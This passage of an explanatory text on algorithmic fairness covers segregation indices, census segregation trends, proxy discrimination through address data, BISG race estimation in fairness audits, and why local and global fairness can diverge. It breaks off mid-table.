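
The Census Bureau calls the result the correlation ratio, or eta-squared. D'Haultfœuille, Girard and Rathelot (2021), in *segregsmall*, call it the Coworker index and write it as a ratio of variances:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)}{P(1-P)}=\frac{0.09}{0.25}=0.36$$

Here p_c is the Black share of neighbourhood c, and the variance gives each resident equal weight. The denominator is the variance under complete separation. The variance ratio also equals the Black share of the average Black resident's neighbourhood minus the Black share of the average white resident's neighbourhood, which in this case is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

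Its square root is Cramér's V, a standard measure of association for tables of counts. V is based on the chi-squared statistic, which compares each cell's count with the count expected if race and neighbourhood were independent. The expected count is 250 people in all four cells, and each actual count differs from it by 150, so chi-squared is 4 × 150²/250 = 360. Dividing by the 1,000 residents gives 0.36, and V = √0.36 = 0.6. V equals D here because the city divides 500–500 by both race and neighbourhood.

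### Cities with the same D

Two variations on the example city have the same D and balanced accuracy as the original but differ from it on every other measure. In the first, North is split into two neighbourhoods, one with 250 Black residents and no white residents, and the other with 150 Black and 100 white residents. In the second, only 100 of the 1,000 residents are Black, but 80% of Black residents still live in North and 80% of white residents still live in South.

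| | Example city | North in two unequal halves | Only 100 Black residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| I(A;C), bits | 0.278 | 0.396 | 0.105 |
| Theil's H | 0.278 | 0.396 | 0.22 |
| Isolation, Black residents | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Variance ratio | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Cramér's V | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Splitting North doesn't change D because Black residents are over-represented in both halves. The best guess is "Black" in each, though the guesser is more certain in one. Sociologists count this as a defect and say that D violates the principle of transfers, which requires the index to fall when Black residents move from a neighbourhood with a higher Black share to one with a lower share. D stays the same if both neighbourhoods are on the same side of the city average, whereas H and the variance ratio fall.

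In the city with few Black residents, D stays at 0.6 because each race's distribution over neighbourhoods is the same as before. But North is now only 31% Black, so the most accurate guess of a resident's race is "white" in every neighbourhood. That guess is right 90% of the time, and knowing the neighbourhood does not improve its accuracy. Whether the dependence is as strong as in the original city depends on the purpose of the measurement. D suits comparing rates between two races, as the fairness criteria do. The variance ratio or mutual information is more informative for inferring an individual's race.

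All these measures can also be calculated for only the people who qualify, the group that matters for equal opportunity. Among the residents of the example city who need care, D is also 0.6.

### Distance between neighbourhoods, and more than two races

Massey and Denton surveyed twenty segregation indices in *The dimensions of residential segregation* (1988) and sorted them into five dimensions, partly by checking which indices rose and fell together across US metropolitan areas. Evenness is how equally the groups are spread over neighbourhoods. Exposure is how likely members of different groups are to live in the same neighbourhood. Concentration is how little land a group occupies, centralization is how close it lives to the city centre, and clustering is how much its neighbourhoods adjoin one another.

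D and H measure evenness, and isolation measures exposure. None of the dependence measures captures the other three dimensions, because A and C contain no spatial information. For example, a city with four all-Black and four all-white neighbourhoods could have them alternate like a chessboard or form two solid blocks, and D, H and V would equal 1 in both cases. The arrangement matters in daily life, since Black and white residents of the chessboard city might share parks and shops. Merging adjacent neighbourhoods into larger areas would also remove the dependence in the chessboard city but preserve most of it in the city with two blocks.

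A city can score high on some dimensions of segregation and low on others. *Death by Segregation* cites a study by Wilkes and Iceland which found that US metropolitan areas with high concentration and centralization tend to score relatively low on evenness, exposure and clustering. Five dimensions may also be more than necessary. *Towards a new paradigm for segregation measurement* describes a later proposal by Reardon and O'Sullivan to combine them into two, one running from isolation to exposure and the other from evenness to clustering. D and H are still the most used indices of evenness.

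D's second limitation is that it compares only two groups at a time. The Census Bureau calculated its indices as if non-Hispanic white people and one minority were the only residents. In a city with many Hispanic residents, a Black–white D leaves out many of the people a model will make decisions about. Mutual information needs no change, because entropy is defined for any number of races. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Patterns and the Multi-Group Entropy Index* uses the multigroup version of H, and *Measures of multigroup segregation* recommends it because it is the only one of six candidates that obeys the principle of transfers with more than two groups. However, a single multigroup figure does not show which groups live apart.

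### Why small neighbourhoods look segregated

Suppose the 1,000 residents of the example city move into 500 two-person houses by lottery, and each house counts as a neighbourhood. About 125 houses will have two Black residents, 125 will have two white residents, and 250 will have one of each. The all-Black houses then contain half of the city's Black residents, the all-white houses contain half of its white residents, and the mixed houses contain the other half of each group. D is therefore ½(0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5. The variance ratio and H are also 0.5, even though nobody chose their neighbours and no rule excluded anyone.

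The lottery scores so high because these indices measure distance from evenness. D would be 0 only if every house held exactly one person of each race. Mazza and Punzo (2015) proved in *On the Upward Bias of the Dissimilarity Index and Its Corrections* that chance never lowers D on average. Allen, Burgess and colleagues point out in *More Reliable Inference for the Dissimilarity Index of Segregation* that this upward bias is worst when units are small or the minority is a small share of the population.

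A rough formula gives the size of the effect. If many neighbourhoods each have K residents and people settle at random, D will be about

$$D^*\approx\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{K\,P(1-P)}}$$

A US census tract, the standard unit in segregation research, typically has 3,000 to 5,000 residents. With 4,000 residents per tract and a Black share of 10%, D*, the dissimilarity index expected if people were assigned to tracts at random, is about 0.02, which is small enough to ignore. In a federated network where each clinic holds 50 records and the Black share is the same, D* is about 0.19. Small samples have the same effect as small neighbourhoods, so 50 survey responses from a tract of 4,000 people give the same bias as a neighbourhood of 50 residents.

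The standard correction comes from Carrington and Troske (1997), in *On Measuring Segregation in Samples with Small Units*. They replace evenness with random allocation as the zero point:

$$D_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{D-D^*}{1-D^*}\qquad\text{if }D\ge D^*$$

For the lottery this gives 0. If the same houses had a D of 0.7, the corrected value would be (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

D'Haultfœuille and colleagues provide software for this correction and for two others, which treat a neighbourhood's observed Black share as a noisy estimate of an underlying probability. The variance ratio is easy to correct in that framework because the share of houses in which both residents are Black estimates the average of the squared probability. In the lottery this share is 0.25, the square of the city's Black share, so the corrected variance ratio is 0. For D in very small units, the method that makes the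 fewest assumptions gives only an upper and a lower limit.

All three methods assume that people settle independently of each other, but family members move together and usually share a race. A correction that counts people will therefore remove too little of the bias for small areas, and counting households would be better.

A fairness study should correct for chance dependence if it tests whether a process such as discrimination sorts people by race. If it tests whether local and global fairness can diverge on a particular dataset, it should use the uncorrected dependence, because an accidental imbalance between clients can make them diverge just as a systematic one can. However, the accidental part of the imbalance will not carry over to new data, such as next year's patients.

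### What the census shows

Logan and Stults calculated D from tract counts for every US metropolitan area. The figures below are averages over metropolitan areas, weighted by the size of the minority group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black–white | 72.7 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.8 | 55.2 |
| Hispanic–white | 50.2 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 48.3 | 45.3 |
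| Asian–white | 40.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 | 40.8 | 40.0 |

Black–white segregation has fallen by about 24 points from about 79 in the 1960s and 1970s. (The text of their report gives 77 for 1980, but its table gives 72.7.) In *Trends in the residential segregation of blacks, Hispanics, and Asians*, Massey and Denton studied 60 metropolitan areas between 1970 and 1980. They found that Black–white segregation fell in some smaller areas of the South and West but changed little in the large cities of the Northeast and Midwest. *The changing spatial pattern of metropolitan racial segregation, 1900–2020* tracked 219 metropolitan areas and found that segregation peaked around 1960 and is now below its 1930 level.

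Hispanic–white and Asian–white segregation has hardly changed by comparison. Isolation has changed more, falling for Black residents and rising for Asian residents. The average Black resident's neighbourhood was 61% Black in 1980 and 41% Black in 2020, while the average Asian resident's went from 18% to 25% Asian. Asian–white D was almost the same in both years, so the rise in Asian isolation reflects the growth of the Asian population.

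The 2020 census is the latest full count. Tract figures for later years come from the American Community Survey, which samples households. Its samples are small enough for random variation to noticeably bias segregation indices, so a small rise in an index may not mean that segregation has risen.

Segregation differs widely between cities, which national averages don't show. Among the 50 metropolitan areas with the largest Black populations, Black–white D in 2020 was highest in Newark (76.6), Milwaukee (75.1) and Detroit (74.5) and lowest in Las Vegas (37.4). Someone who knew only a resident's tract could guess whether they were Black or white with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.88 in Newark and 0.69 in Las Vegas. Among the 50 areas with the largest Hispanic populations, Hispanic–white D ranged from 61.3 in Salinas, California, to 24.4 in Laredo, Texas.

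Segregation has fallen fastest where few Black people live. In areas less than 5% Black, the average segregation score fell from 56 to 34 between 1980 and 2020. In areas more than 20% Black, it fell by only two points in the last decade. Kansas City is an exception among the larger areas, with a drop from 69.2 to 51.6 in twenty years.

The ranking of cities also depends on the index. Newark has a D of 76.6 and Jackson, Mississippi, has 54.9, but the average Black resident of Jackson lives in a tract that is 67% Black, compared with 56% in Newark. Black residents make up a much larger share of Jackson's population, and isolation rises with that share. A paper that calls one of these cities "more segregated" needs to specify the measure.

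How race is coded also affects these figures. Logan and Stults count non-Hispanic people who reported being Black and another race as Black, but count as white only those who reported no other race. A medical dataset that records one race per patient may classify the same people differently.

### What counts as strong

Demographers usually call a D of 60 or more very high, 30 to 60 moderate, and up to 30 low. By these cut-offs, the average Black–white value is now moderate. Pittsburgh, at 59.4, is also moderate, while New Orleans, at 60.2, is very high. The cut-offs are conventions for describing cities, and fairness research has more direct ways to judge how strongly race and neighbourhood depend on each other.

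At the national average dissimilarity index (D) of 55.2 out of 100, the best guess of whether someone is Black or white from their census tract has a balanced accuracy of 0.78. D is also the largest difference in selection rates between Black and white people that a model can produce while treating everyone in the same neighbourhood alike.

The averages that Logan and Stults report give a rough variance ratio for the country. In 2020 the average Black resident of a metropolitan area lived in a tract that was 41% Black. The average Black share was 9% in the tracts of white residents, 12% for Hispanic residents and 10% for Asian residents, or about 10% for everyone who is not Black. The variance ratio for Black residents against everyone else is the difference between 41% and 10%, about 0.31, and Cramér's V is about 0.56. These estimates treat all metropolitan areas as one population, so they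 include differences between cities as well as within them.

A V of 0.56 is a strong association for social data, where most variables are only loosely related. It is still far too weak to determine a person's race from their address, since the average Black resident lives in a tract where most people are not Black. "Highly correlated" fairly describes the link between race and neighbourhood for Black and white residents in Newark, Milwaukee or Detroit, but it overstates the link in Las Vegas, and for Asian and white residents in most cities. A study that relies on the claim should report the index for its own data.

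### Measures in fairness papers

Fairness papers seldom need the sociologists' vocabulary because they have their own ways to describe dependence. Some, like Hamman and Dutta, use mutual information. Others describe the procedure that produced the dependence. *FAIR-FATE* (2022) divides criminal-justice records from the COMPAS dataset among ten clients. For each combination of race and outcome, it draws the clients' shares separately from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter σ. The shares approach equality as σ goes to infinity and are very unequal when σ is small. But σ does not measure the resulting dependence. Two draws with the same σ can differ a good deal in D, and there is no equivalent of σ to look up for a real city such as Detroit.

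*How Segregation Patterns Affect the Availability of Fair District Plans* (2022), a study of fairness in electoral districting, uses D to measure the segregation of synthetic cities. D works well for this because the same formula applies to synthetic cities and census data, so readers can compare the two.

The most inventive borrowing is by Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*. They wanted to know whether people's responses to a model would push social groups further apart in their qualifications, such as study habits, and they measured this with three of Massey and Denton's dimensions. The difficulty was that people described by a list of features don't live in neighbourhoods. Their simulation created some:

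1. Train a model to predict students' grades from a dataset on student performance.
2. For each student, find the person in the data whose imitation would bring the largest gain in predicted grade after subtracting the effort. Effort depends on how unusual the change is within the student's own group.
3. If the net gain is positive, let the student copy that person's changeable features.
4. Treat each imitated person as the centre of a neighbourhood, and assign every student to the nearest centre.
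5. Calculate the segregation indices between women and men before and after the changes.

To measure evenness, they chose the Atkinson index, which belongs to the same family of dependence measures. With its weighting parameter at 0.5, the index is 1 minus the square of the overlap between the two groups' distributions. The overlap is the sum of √(Pr(c | Black) × Pr(c | white)) over neighbourhoods. In the example city, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the index is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. They redefined "centralization" as the share of the minority group with above-average predictions, and "clustering" as the extent to which members of that group had similar features.

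Segregation rose under some models and fell under others. Heidari and colleagues then added a fairness constraint during training. A mild constraint reduced clustering, but a strong one increased it beyond the original level. Evenness barely changed in either case. They attribute the reversal to two opposing effects. A woman who receives a better prediction has less reason to change, but she also becomes a role model for others.

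These indices measure dependence between group and position in feature space, so they don't show where anyone lives. They also require researchers to make choices that the census settles in advance for residential data, above all how to measure the distance between two people and where to draw neighbourhood boundaries. Heidari and colleagues add that separation need not be unfair, since groups may willingly specialise in different skills. That argument is harder to make for housing, because covenants and lending rules shaped where people live.

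## Predicting race from an address

In the example city, a guess at a resident's race from the neighbourhood alone is right 80% of the time. A model trained on records with an address column can use the same information, even without a race column. Some developers leave race out of the data in the hope of making decisions fair, which researchers call fairness through unawareness.

### Deleting the race column

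Suppose that the clinics in both neighbourhoods used to offer care to 80% of white patients and 40% of Black patients, with no medical reason for the difference. A developer deletes the race column and trains a model on these past decisions, with neighbourhood as its only input. In North, where 80% of residents are Black, the clinic offered care to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48% of patients. In South, the clinic offered care to 72%. The model can learn only these two rates.

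If the clinics now offer care by lottery at these rates, 52.8% of Black residents and 67.2% of white residents get it. The racial gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 14.4, which is 0.36 of its former size and matches the city's variance ratio. Whenever past decisions depended only on race, a model that uses only the neighbourhood keeps a fraction of the gap equal to the variance ratio.

Clinics rarely allocate care by lottery, however. If the model recommends care wherever the rate is above 50%, everyone in South gets care and nobody in North does. Care then goes to 80% of white residents and 20% of Black residents, a gap of 60 points. This is larger than the gap in the clinics' own decisions, even though the model has no race column.

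Calders and Verwer (2010) found a similar result in real data, though for gender rather than race, in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) give the figures in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*. The task was to predict from US census records who had a high income. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women did, a gap of 19 percentage points. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats a person's features as independent of each other within each income class, widened the gap to 34 points in its predictions. Deleting the gender column reduced it only to 28 points, because other columns carried information about gender.

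This is called the "redlining effect", a name Kamishima and colleagues credit to Calders and Verwer. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trace it to an earlier paper of their own and define it as the finding that removing a sensitive attribute does not always remove the discrimination. The name is slightly misleading, because the effect can occur without a map or any intent to discriminate.

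One response is to delete the proxies as well. Kamiran and Calders do this as a baseline, removing the attributes that correlate most with the sensitive one. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that a proxy can carry information a decision legitimately needs. For example, a clinic's neighbourhood may help predict illness. Kamishima and colleagues instead keep the features and add a training penalty that grows with the mutual information between the decision and the sensitive attribute. Their method needs data on that attribute, so a developer who never collected race can't use it.

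### Redlining on purpose

A lender who wants to avoid Black customers can use the link between race and neighbourhood to redline without ever recording race. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, looked for a way to find such practices in data on past decisions. They pointed out that deleting the discriminatory attributes is not enough when background knowledge, such as census data, is also available.

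The longer journal version, by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, works through a hypothetical example. A lender rates 25% of applicants in New York as bad credit risks, but 95% of those in neighbourhood 10451. The census shows that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are Black. Of every 100 applicants there, at most 5 escaped the bad rating, and even if all 5 were Black, 75 of the 80 Black applicants did not. The rate for Black applicants in 10451 is therefore at least 94%, or about 3.7 times the city's. In general, if the lender refuses a share r of a neighbourhood and a share p of its residents are Black, it refuses at least

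$$1-\frac{1-r}{p}$$

of the Black residents.

The bound is informative here because North's refusal rate and its share of Black patients are both high. The old clinics refused 52% of patients in North, where 80% are Black, so they must have refused at least 1 − 0.48/0.8 = 40% of Black patients there. The refusal rate for the whole city is also 40%, so the test detects no disparity, even though the clinics refused Black patients three times as often as white ones.

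The calculation can't establish motive either, and Ruggieri and colleagues count a rule as indirect discrimination whether or not anyone intended the burden. It also doesn't show that the lender treated white neighbours better, because by the same arithmetic at least 75% of white applicants in 10451 got the bad rating too. Saxena and colleagues cite a real case with the same ambiguity. ProPublica found that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid more for car insurance than equally risky drivers in mostly white ones, but the premiums alone don't show whether an insurer set its prices with race in mind.

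### Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding

The link between race and neighbourhood can enable discrimination, but auditors also use it to detect discrimination when nobody recorded race. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but generally bars them from collecting applicants' race for loans other than mortgages. Voting researchers often lack data on race too. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, had to estimate voters' race because California, like the vast majority of states, does not ask for it at registration.

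The standard tool is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the late 2000s. It starts from the person's surname and updates the result with the address:

$$\Pr(r\mid s,g)=\frac{\Pr(r\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}\Pr(r'\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r')}$$

Here r is a race, s a surname and g a census area. The calculation has four steps.

1. Look up the surname in the Census Bureau's table, which gives the racial breakdown of the people who carry it. According to *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023), the 2010 table lists 162,254 surnames and covers 90% of the population.
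2. For each race, find the share of its members who live in the person's area.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each race.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that, in the example city, 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. For a resident of North with this surname, the products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for Black and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for white, so the probability that the resident is Black is 0.24/0.38 = 63%. For a resident of South, it is 0.06/0.62 = 10%. Living in North multiplies the odds of being Black by four, because Black residents are four times as likely as white residents to live there.

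The formula assumes that surname and location are independent among people of the same race, or Pr(g | r, s) = Pr(g | r). This assumption fails when relatives live near each other. It also fails when racial categories are broad, as *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) explains. The census counts people of Indian and Korean descent both as Asian, but an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) relaxes the assumption by using voter lists, which show how common each surname is in each place. Another extension, BIFSG, adds first names.

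### How often the guess is right

North Carolina asks voters for their race, so researchers can check predictions of race there. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, applied BIFSG to 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes and assigned each voter the most probable race. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Race the voter reported | Voters | Voters who got the right label | Labels of this kind that were right |
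|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 74% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 20% |

The method labelled 81% of voters correctly, though labelling everyone white would have been right 67% of the time. Of the voters it labelled Black, 73.9% were Black. Xin and colleagues describe this figure as the method's accuracy in classifying Black voters, but the method identified 65% of Black voters and labelled another 32% white.

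*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG mislabelled 15.1% of voters in Florida, which also records voters' race, and missed 99% of people in the "Other" category.

Other validation figures look better because they measure how well BISG ranks people by probability. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* reports concordance statistics of 0.95 for Hispanic people, 0.94 for Asian and Pacific Islander people and 0.93 for Black and for white people. A concordance of 0.93 for Black people means that 93% of the time, BISG gives a randomly chosen Black person a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen person who is not Black. The method can rank people this well and still mislabel many of them. For example, a Black resident of a mostly white suburb may get a 40% probability of being Black, far higher than the neighbours get, and still be labelled white.

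BISG, which combines surnames with location, has predicted race better than either alone in many datasets, including Medicare records, according to Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) notes that ZIP codes provide most of the improvement from adding location, although the much smaller census blocks give the best results. The benefit probably differs by race. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* finds that surnames alone work well for Asian people, whose names overlap little with those of other groups. Black and white Americans share many more surnames, so telling them apart depends more on the address.

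The benefit also depends on segregation. Suppose half the residents of the example city have surnames like the one above, whose bearers are 30% Black, and the other half have surnames whose bearers are 70% Black. In the segregated city, the neighbourhood outweighs the surname for everyone, and the best guess is right for 80% of residents. If the same people lived in two evenly mixed neighbourhoods, the location terms would cancel out of the formula, and the best guess would follow the surname and be right for 70%.

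Real addresses often leave considerable doubt about a person's race. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) used census tract alone to assign race in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They labelled an applicant only if one group's share of the tract exceeded a threshold. A 50% threshold left 6.5% of applicants unlabelled, and a 90% threshold left 63% unlabelled. Since Black–white segregation is falling, addresses should gradually become less useful for predicting race.

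Xin and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that BIFSG's errors grow as ZIP codes become more homogeneous, because they measure how far the method miscounts each race in a ZIP code. In a mixed area, mistakes in the two directions cancel. If a neighbourhood is half Black and an auditor guesses by tossing a coin, about half the labels will be wrong but the totals will be about right. In North, an auditor who guesses from location alone will call everyone Black, which is wrong for only 20% of residents but overcounts Black residents by 100. In the North Carolina data, the count of "Black" labels rose by about 122 for every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the average mix, so BIFSG makes the state look more segregated than it is. (Xin and colleagues define the miscount as true minus labelled, but their coefficients agree with their own table of labels only if it is labelled minus true.)

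### Audits with guessed race

An auditor can use each person's race probabilities in two ways. The thresholded method assigns a single race to everyone whose probability is high enough, then compares the groups as if the labels were true. The weighted method counts a person with a 63% chance of being Black as 0.63 of a Black person and 0.37 of a white one. BISG was designed to estimate totals, and *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* warns against using it to label individuals, but many audits do.

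Chen and colleagues worked out when each method gets the racial gap wrong. Their examples use two neighbourhoods, one rich and 70% white, the other poor and 70% Black, though the paper calls the races a and b. In the first, a bank lends to everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. In the second, richer applicants still do better, but within each neighbourhood the bank approves Black applicants more often, at 80% against 70% in the rich one and 30% against 20% in the poor one. The table also includes the old clinics from the example city, which discriminated by race and treated the two neighbourhoods alike. In all three cases the auditor knows only where people live, and the gap is the white rate minus the Black rate in percentage points.

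| | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank decides by neighbourhood only | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Bank also favours Black applicants within neighbourhoods | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Clinics decide by race only | 40 | 24 | 14.4 |

Under the bank's first policy, thresholding makes the gap in loans between Black and white residents look larger than it is. The auditor counts the 30 Black residents of the rich neighbourhood, who all got loans, as white, and the 30 white residents of the poor neighbourhood, who got none, as Black. In the clinics, thresholding makes the gap in care look smaller than it is, because some of the people the auditor counts as Black in North are white patients who got care at the higher rate.

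The weighted method has only one source of error. If Z is whatever the auditor uses to guess race, then in a large sample the estimated rate for Black people differs from the true rate by

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf 1\{A=\text{Black}\},\,\hat Y\mid Z)\bigr]}{\Pr(A=\text{Black})}$$

The covariance is zero if Black and white people with the same Z get the same treatment on average. It is negative if Black people do worse than their white neighbours, and the method then understates the gap. For the clinics, the covariance in each neighbourhood is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.064, so the auditor's estimate for Black patients is too high by 0.064/0.5 = 0.128, at 52.8% instead of 40%.

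The lottery based on neighbourhood alone would also give care to 52.8% of Black residents, so the figure is correct for the lottery. An auditor who knows only neighbourhoods will measure a gap of 14.4 points in both cases, even though the clinics' true gap is 40 points.

The dominant error depends on whether outcomes vary with place or with race within a place. In the mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that thresholding overstated the gaps between white and minority applicants, mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their group predominates had lower approval rates than those elsewhere. Weighting understated the gaps. Lowering the threshold reduced the overstatement, but only because two opposing errors happened to offset, so Chen and colleagues advise against relying on it.

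Xin and colleagues studied car insurance premiums, which in their data varied only by ZIP code, age and gender. Using the race that voters reported, they found that Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. Using predicted race, they found a difference of $3.42. McCartan and colleagues studied party registration in North Carolina, where Black and white neighbours often differ sharply. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points, but the estimate from the most popular BISG-based method was 24.1.

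These errors matter because regulators have acted on such estimates. According to Xin and colleagues, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau inferred race by proxy in cases it brought against car lenders between 2013 and 2016, starting with Ally Bank. Chen and colleagues report that BISG supported a $98 million fine against one major car lender. Republican staff in Congress dismissed the bureau's approach as "junk science". The method has a predictable flaw, but it can hide discrimination as well as exaggerate it.

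### Corrections and bounds

McCartan and colleagues propose a correction called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and recorded characteristics. Differences in outcome between surnames must then come from race.

In North, the old clinic offered care to 54.7% of patients with mostly white surnames, 63% of whom are Black, and to 43.9% of patients with mostly Black surnames, 90% of whom are Black. The rate of care falls by 11 points as the share of Black patients rises by 27. If that trend held, going from an all-white group to an all-Black group would lower the rate by 40 points, which is the true gap. Under the neighbourhood lottery, both surname groups in North would get care at a rate of 48%, so the auditor would find no gap inside the neighbourhood. Surnames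 therefore let the auditor distinguish the old clinics from the lottery, which location alone cannot do.

In the voter data, BIRDiE estimated the gap in party registration at 48.5 points, with 80% less error than the standard method. McCartan and colleagues then applied it to US tax records, which do not include race. Black and Hispanic filers were much less likely than white and Asian filers to claim the mortgage interest deduction, and differences in home ownership alone could not explain this.

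The correction fails if decision-makers respond directly to names, for example if an employer rejects applicants with Black-sounding surnames. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) addresses another failure, where location violates the method's assumptions. It proposes predicting race from the surname alone, which makes the estimate noisier.

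Kallus and colleagues avoid such assumptions and calculate the full range of gaps consistent with the data. For the old clinics, an auditor with census data knows that 240 of North's 500 patients and 360 of South's 500 got care, and how many patients of each race each clinic had. If as many white patients as possible got care, only 140 Black patients did, all of them in North, and the rate of care is 64 points higher for white patients. If as many Black patients as possible got care, 340 did, and the rate is 16 points higher for Black patients. Any gap between these two is consistent with the records.

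In a city with two evenly mixed neighbourhoods and the same 600 offers of care, the possible gap would range from 80 points in one direction to 80 in the other. The auditor is less uncertain in a segregated city, but that is also where a developer's model can learn the most about race from an address. Surnames narrow the range further, but if a lender is accused of a modest gap, the range may still include zero.

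Direct data on race would answer more questions than any of these methods. Mortgage lenders already have to record it, so Chen and colleagues could check their estimates against it. For insurance, Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold data on customers' race and run the tests without sharing that data with the insurer.

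## Fair within each neighbourhood, unfair across the city

Suppose both clinics in the example city now record race, and each treats its Black and white patients alike. North's clinic is overstretched and reaches only half of the people who need care, while South's reaches 80%. Each clinic satisfies equal opportunity on its own, but most Black residents depend on the worse one.

| | In need, North | Get care, North | In need, South | Get care, South | Get care, whole city |
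|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 160 | 80 | 40 | 32 | 112 of 200 (56%) |
| White | 20 | 10 | 80 | 64 | 74 of 100 (74%) |

The racial gap is 18 percentage points, although neither clinic treats anyone differently because of race.

### Deriving the gap

Duan and colleagues derive the general formula in the appendix to their 2024 paper. Let r_c be the share of qualified people in neighbourhood c whom the model approves. Under local equal opportunity, r_c is the same for both races.

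The citywide approval rate for qualified Black people is the average of the neighbourhood rates, weighted by where qualified Black people live:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\text{Black})=\sum_c \Pr(C=c\mid Y=1,\text{Black})\;r_c$$

The rate for qualified white people has the same r_c but different weights. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{gap}=\sum_c\bigl[\Pr(C=c\mid Y=1,\text{Black})-\Pr(C=c\mid Y=1,\text{white})\bigr]\;r_c$$

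For the example city this is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.8 = −0.18. The minus sign means Black people do worse.

Duan and colleagues point out that the gap is zero if race and neighbourhood are independent among the qualified, because every bracket is then zero. It is also zero if r_c is the same everywhere, because the brackets always add up to zero. In a city with two neighbourhoods, the gap is zero only in these two cases. With three or more, the terms can also cancel by chance. For example, if the brackets are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3 and the approval rates are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, the gap is zero even though neither condition holds.

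The same derivation works for statistical parity, except that the weights are shares of all residents instead of qualified residents, and r_c is the approval rate for everyone in the neighbourhood.

A perfect model finds everyone who needs care, so it has r_c = 1 in every neighbourhood and satisfies equal opportunity both locally and globally. A locally fair model therefore has a citywide gap in equal opportunity only if it misses a larger share of the people who need care in some neighbourhoods than in others. But even a perfect model can violate statistical parity globally. Suppose 40% of North's residents and 20% of South's need care, whatever their race. The model would have local statistical parity, though it would serve 36% of Black residents and 24% of white residents across the city.

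### How large the gap can be

The dissimilarity index, D, limits the size of the gap. Consider the neighbourhoods where qualified Black people are over-represented. Their brackets are positive and add up to D, measured among the qualified. The other brackets add up to −D. The sum is largest when every over-represented neighbourhood has the highest approval rate and every other neighbourhood has the lowest, and smallest when it's the other way round. Therefore

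$$|\text{gap}|\;\le\;D\times(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$$

In the example city, the limit is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which equals the actual gap. With two neighbourhoods, the gap always equals the limit. With more neighbourhoods, the gap is usually smaller than the limit because the best and worst service rarely correspond exactly to race.

For statistical parity, D covers all residents, so the census figures apply directly. If a model approves Black and white residents of the same census tract at equal rates, and its rates differ by at most 30 percentage points between tracts, the citywide gap between their approval rates can be as large as about 23 points in Newark, where D is 0.766, and about 11 points in Las Vegas, where D is 0.374.

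The limit can also prove that a model is locally unfair. Approval rates can differ by at most 100 points between neighbourhoods, so a locally fair model can't have a citywide gap between Black and white residents larger than D. If their approval rates in Las Vegas were 45 points apart, which is more than the city's D, the model must have approved Black and white neighbours at different rates in at least some tracts. A gap of 30 points could come from unequal treatment of either neighbours or places, so it wouldn't by itself show whether the model is locally fair.

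A clinic usually serves an area larger than a tract. Merging tracts can lower D but never raise it, so the largest possible citywide gap is smaller for a model that is fair within each of a few large areas than for one that is fair within each tract. If one clinic served the whole city, local and global fairness would be the same.

### Unfair clinics that balance out

Global fairness doesn't imply local fairness either. Duan and colleagues call this obvious and don't prove it. Suppose each clinic in the example city approves 60% of qualified people from its neighbourhood's majority race and 90% of those from its minority race.

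| | Approved in North | Approved in South | Approved in the whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 96 of 160 (60%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 132 of 200 (66%) |
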